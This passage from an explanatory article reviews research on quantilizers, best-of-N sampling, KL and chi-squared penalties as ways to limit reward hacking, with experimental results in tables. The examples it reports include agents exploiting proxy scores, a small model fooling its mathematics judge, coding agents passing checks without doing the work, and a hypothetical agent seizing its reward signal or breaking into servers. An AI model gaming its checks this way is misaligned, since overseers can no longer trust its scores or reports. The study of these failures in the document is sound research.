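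The quantilizer wandered until it had visited every tile. It then picked a tile at random from those whose observed reward reached a threshold, went there and stayed. Its base distribution gave every tile the same probability and was not based on human behaviour. The experiment compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns which moves lead to the most reward and usually makes them, and with a softer version that chooses moves at random but favours the better ones. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

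| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softer Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent found the false tile and spent nearly all its time there. The quantilizer's observed reward was about as high, but its true reward was much higher in most versions of the test. The results varied widely between runs because one random pick determined where the agent spent the rest of its time.

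With four goal tiles, four of the five tiles above the threshold are genuine, so a random pick should be worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average, which is close to what the experiment found. With one goal tile, the pick should be worth 0.45, but the actual results were lower and fell sharply as the threshold rose. The threshold should have made no difference, because no tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds allow the same tiles. The differences are too large to be chance, so the program probably did not follow the definition exactly.

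The same work proves that a quantilizer of this kind does well when good states greatly outnumber false ones. If at most one state in 1,000 is false, the agent eventually loses at most about 0.06 reward per step, where the highest reward is 1. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half of the states are worth 0.5 or more. The grid did not meet the last condition, since most of its tiles were worth 0.1.

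Randomness alone is not enough. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 possible moves lead to a false state and one to a good state. An agent that picks a move at random will nearly always end up in the false state, while one that picks a state at random will end up there half the time. Choosing randomly among whole policies can fail similarly if many high-scoring policies collect their reward from the same false state. A more general version of the quantilizer avoids this by requiring the policies in the draw to earn their rewards in different states. This design is theoretical and needs too much data and computation to be practical.

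The work also speculates about CoastRunners, OpenAI's boat race, where circling the lagoon added 20 per cent to the score. A quantilizer willing to give up that gain could choose from a large range of winning policies and would probably finish the race. Seizing the reward signal could increase observed reward much more, so a quantilizer might have to give up far more to avoid it.

### Learning from recorded games

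Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human players. In each of three simulated tasks, he gave the agents a proxy score that he knew a maximizer could exploit, and used the true score only to judge the results.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finishing line | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
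| Hopper: move a simulated one-legged robot forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball: play an Atari game without a certain trick | 380 | Score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the best fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy that fraction. He used values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. The imitator was the same kind of network, trained on all the demonstrations, and the maximizer learned by trial and error to raise the proxy score.

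The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximizer in all three tasks. This is weak evidence in their favour, because Carey had chosen proxies that would mislead a maximizer. Imitation is the more important comparison, since it ignores the proxy and needs no extra work. The quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only at the smallest fraction, although Carey writes in his summary that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

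Hopper suits the method because players who make the hopper lean forward also tend to move it well, so the demonstrations with the most lean were better than average. Hopper also had the most data. At q = 0.01, the network could learn from about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Four games are very few for learning pinball from screen images.

Video Pinball was the only task in which Carey's theorems gave the quantilizer a guarantee, because the unstated part of the score could only be a penalty. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but the network only approximated one. Making q smaller should have raised the score in the game, but Carey found no clear trend. The network had apparently not learned to reproduce the better games, so the result is little evidence of whether choosing those games was a good idea.

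### Drawing more candidates

Language models avoid part of this difficulty because a developer can sample as many complete answers as they want without training a new imitator on the best ones. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Like a quantilizer with q = 1/N, it makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model.

The cap helps only with answers that are rare in the base model. At N = 512, an answer that the base model gives one time in a million has at most about one chance in 2,000 of being the final choice. But suppose the base model makes a certain mistake one time in 200, and the scorer wrongly gives answers with that mistake the highest scores. There is then a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the 512 answers contains the mistake, in which case best-of-N will choose an answer that has it.

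In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this effect with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The model answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning problems). The proxy was a reward model's score for each answer, and the true score was whether the chosen answer was correct.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3 per cent as N grew, then fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, it fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, so the reward model selected a wrong answer almost every time. Yu and colleagues cite earlier reports of the same rise and fall, including two from 2025 by Huang and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues.

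Their remedy, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network on the language model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer, meaning the numbers the reward model computes on the way to a score. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and poorly for strange ones, so the size of its error measures how atypical an answer is. The selector subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. Yu and colleagues also tested a selector that ignored the score and picked the most typical answer. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at N = 512.

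| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Typicality only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that favouring typical outputs reduces reward hacking. Results on GSM8K may overstate the method's benefit, because the model usually gets those problems right, so its typical answers tend to be correct. BigBench-Hard is a better test, because accuracy there was low and Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on GSM8K. Picking the most typical answer still prevented nearly all of the fall in accuracy.

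On both benchmarks that were new to the network, typicality alone did better than typicality combined with the reward model's score, apparently because the score was misleading. A misleading score is a problem for any quantilizer too, since a quantilizer relies on the proxy score being a reasonable guide to which typical actions are best.

Accuracy also depends on how typicality is measured. On GSM8K at N = 512, it was 81.0 per cent when the network learned to predict the reward model's internal representation, but at most 74.9 per cent when it learned to predict the outputs of a random network. An answer can be typical in most respects but unusual in those that affect its score.

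Caution penalizes each answer separately. Huang and colleagues instead kept the overall distribution of selected answers close to the model's own. Yu and colleagues consider this constraint too conservative because it penalizes every kind of unusual answer equally, including answers that are better than usual.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, examined physical safety in simulated robots. They used a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress on the task and for safety, with equal weight. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest total score, and then the process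 repeated.

Khattar and colleagues introduced one of three errors into the simulator but kept the world in which the robot acted accurate. The simulator either placed objects about 10 centimetres from their true positions, made the robot's arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each at every setting, and counted a task as safely completed if the robot reached the goal without breaking any safety rule.

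Over all 60 tasks, drawing 75 candidates instead of 1 still helped slightly, raising safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent and reducing the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With an accurate simulator, safe completion rose to 49.8 per cent and the share with a violation fell to 4.5 per cent. The simulator's errors therefore removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

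Performance on some groups of tasks got worse as N grew. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82 per cent at N = 30 to 70 per cent at N = 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Chance could account for a drop of that size, because Khattar and colleagues chose these examples for showing the effect and each figure comes from only 50 attempts.

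A further analysis by Khattar and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They took saved decisions, each with 75 candidates, and applied a stricter rule that rejected every candidate the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The chosen movement was still unsafe in 95 decisions when the rule could choose from the first five candidates, and in 161 when it could choose from all 75. Part of the rise may come from decisions in which none of the first five candidates looked safe, which they left out of the count. A stricter safety rule cannot catch these movements if it relies on the same faulty simulator.

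The number of unsafe choices rose by about 70 per cent while N rose fifteenfold. The cap allows any particular movement to become 15 times as likely as before, so the increase was far below the worst case.

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to exp(β × score), so β = 0 ignores the scores and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N. Soft best-of-N is closer to a quantilizer than ordinary best-of-N is, because it does not always take the top candidate.

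The best settings of β raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent when it responded too strongly. Violations fell by two or three percentage points. With errors in the objects' positions, the gain was only about one point. These gains are modest and probably slightly overstated, because the best value of β differed for each kind of error and Khattar and colleagues found it by trying several. A designer who did not know what was wrong with the simulator would not know which value to use.

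They also tried reweighting the scores for safety and progress, using saved examples whose accurate scores they knew. In the hardest human-safety tasks, this raised safe completion at N = 75 from 70 to 86 per cent. But across all the tasks set aside for testing, it made little difference when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and reduced both completion and safety when the arm responded too weakly.

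### The KL penalty

Best-of-N leaves the base model unchanged and picks from what it produces. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so an answer that was once almost impossible can become routine. Developers often restrain this with a KL penalty, and train the model to maximize

average proxy score − λ × KL divergence

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If γ(a) is the probability that the original model gives output a, and π(a) is the probability after training, the divergence is

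Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/γ(a))

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain the usual reason for the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers from the original model, so it is most reliable for answers like those. The penalty keeps the trained model close to them.

A quantilizer has a similar purpose, but it limits each action separately, whereas the KL penalty depends on an average. Suppose training makes the perverse cancer plan 1,000 times as likely, raising its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and reduces everything else in proportion. The plan adds 0.01 × ln(1,000), or about 0.07 nats, to the divergence, and the slight reduction in everything else subtracts about 0.01. The total is about 0.06 nats, a very small divergence for such a large change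 in the plan's probability.

A quantilizer has a divergence of ln(1/q), so one with the same divergence has a q of about 0.94. It could make the perverse plan at most 1.06 times as likely, or about 1 chance in 94,000. The KL penalty rises only slightly when a rare action becomes much more likely, because it weights the increase by the action's new probability, which here is still only 1 in 100.

The shape of the best policy under a KL penalty makes the difference clearer. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give the known formula:

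π(a) is proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/λ)

Soft best-of-N approximates the same policy when N is large. Under this formula, an output's advantage grows exponentially with its score. A quantilizer gives no extra weight to higher scores above its threshold, so if 20 is already above the threshold, a plan gains nothing by scoring 100 instead.

In the cancer example, with λ at about 21, the best policy under the KL penalty chooses the perverse plan roughly one time in 1,000, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But its average score is only about 2, compared with the quantilizer's 20.1, because it still chooses leaflet campaigns most of the time. With λ reduced to 10, it chooses the perverse plan 15 per cent of the time and the excellent programmes only 5 per cent. Once the hidden cost is subtracted, the policy does no better than imitation at any value of λ.

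This comparison puts the KL penalty at a disadvantage because the perverse plan scores five times as much as anything else. The penalty works much better when no output can score far above the good ones. For example, if designers capped all scores at 20, a small enough λ would give almost exactly the quantilizer's result.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

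The earlier heavy-tailed example, in which an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², shows how this can happen. Suppose a model learns to give, one time in 1,000, an answer from the most overrated trillionth of its original output, and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02 nats. Those answers are overrated by two million points on average, so the average proxy score rises by about 2,000 points, while true quality hardly changes. Even with λ set to 1,000, the penalty would subtract only about 20 points.

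If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the most overrated trillionth would be overrated by only about 7 points. The same change in behaviour would then raise the average score by 0.007, and a λ of 1 would be enough to discourage it.

The quantilizer's cap holds however heavy the tail is. In the heavy-tailed example, the average error under the original model is 2, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cannot choose answers that are overrated by more than 200 on average. Best-of-100 has the same limit. This prevents the unlimited gap between score and quality that a KL penalty allows, but it does not guarantee that the chosen answers are good.

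Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails by searching for outputs that existing reward models score unusually highly. The results were consistent with light-tailed errors in the models they examined, which suggests that the theorem's bad case was not a common cause of reward hacking in 2024. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

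Ackermann and colleagues report that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models left it out in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one. Training still begins from the original model, but the objective no longer penalizes the new model for moving away from it.

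Leaving out the penalty is reasonable if the check is very hard to cheat. But the agents that METR tested on coding tasks often found ways to pass a check without doing the work, and without a penalty the training objective does not discourage such rare behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues themselves warn that leaving out the penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

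Ackermann and colleagues propose a training method that steers the model away from narrow peaks in the reward, rather than keeping its behaviour typical. They argue that hacked rewards often lie on such peaks, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score while its real quality changes more gradually. In one run, a small model learned to fool the language model judging its mathematics, even though the judge had the correct answers, and the small model's real performance collapsed. The new method prevented this. They report that it did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, but they have not shown that it avoids broad, flat errors. For example, a judge that overrated every long answer by about the same amount could still mislead the model.

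### Comparing the states an agent reaches

The KL penalty used on language models compares the probabilities of outputs. For an agent that acts many times, it has the same weakness as quantilizing each step separately, which led to the ten monthly cuts to heart care.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example with a simulated diabetic patient in *Correlated Proxies*. One policy gives slightly less insulin than the original policy at each step, because the proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Each dose looks nearly normal, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual doses barely rises, while a penalty on unusual glucose levels rises immediately. Quantilal control also compares how often an agent visits each state, but it had not been tested in experiments like these.

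Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the new and base policies distribute their time among states and actions. It equals the new policy's share of time in each state and action divided by the base policy's share, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

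KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² increases much more when something rare becomes far more likely. Raising the probability of the perverse cancer plan from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 gives a χ² of about 10. The quantilizer that gives the plan a probability of 1 in 94,000 has the same KL divergence but a χ² of only 0.06.

A limit on χ² is still looser than a cap. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² of 99. Another agent with the same χ² could choose the perverse plan about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the quantilizer. A limit on KL divergence is much looser, since an agent with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer could choose the plan 46 per cent of the time.

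The theorem relies on the true correlation, which designers could easily misestimate. If they examined 10,000 cancer plans and found no perverse one, the proxy score would match true worth in every case, and they would calculate a correlation of 1. Including the perverse plan at its real frequency lowers the correlation to about −0.07, because that one plan does so much harm. The cancer score would then not meet the definition of a proxy, so the theorem's guarantee would not apply. A correlation estimated from ordinary cases can therefore miss the kind of harm that quantilizers are meant to limit.

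Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings:

- **Traffic.** A few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely.
- **Pandemic.** A policy sets the level of restrictions during a simulated outbreak of COVID-19. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
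- **Glucose.** A policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true goal is their health, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin.
- **Language model.** A small reward model supplies the proxy for a chatbot's answers, and a larger, more reliable one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

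The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best strength for each penalty. Higher numbers are better, so negative numbers are better when they are closer to zero. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
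| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agents did worse than the base policy in every setting. In the glucose task, a penalty based on actions made training safe, but the agent did no better than the base policy. A penalty based on visited states and actions recovered 86 per cent of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task it recovered only about 11 per cent, so staying close to the base policy prevented most of the benefit as well as the harm.

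The choice between χ² and KL divergence mattered less. For the language model, χ² did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs with the KL penalty. Comparing states without actions did not always help. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone gave −2.18, barely better than the base policy and much worse than both penalties on actions.

A chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt visits no later states, so the two comparisons are the same for the language model. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. If an agent broke into another company's servers through a series of routine commands, each command might look fairly normal, but the agent would reach a state that the original model hardly ever reached. Detecting this requires an estimate of how often the original model reaches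 each kind of state. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained one by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. This was feasible because they could run the base policy in their simulators as often as they liked.

Their results also depend on knowing the true reward, which they used to pick the best strength for each penalty. Designers of a real system would have to choose the strengths without it. Penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so designers would have more room for error with them.
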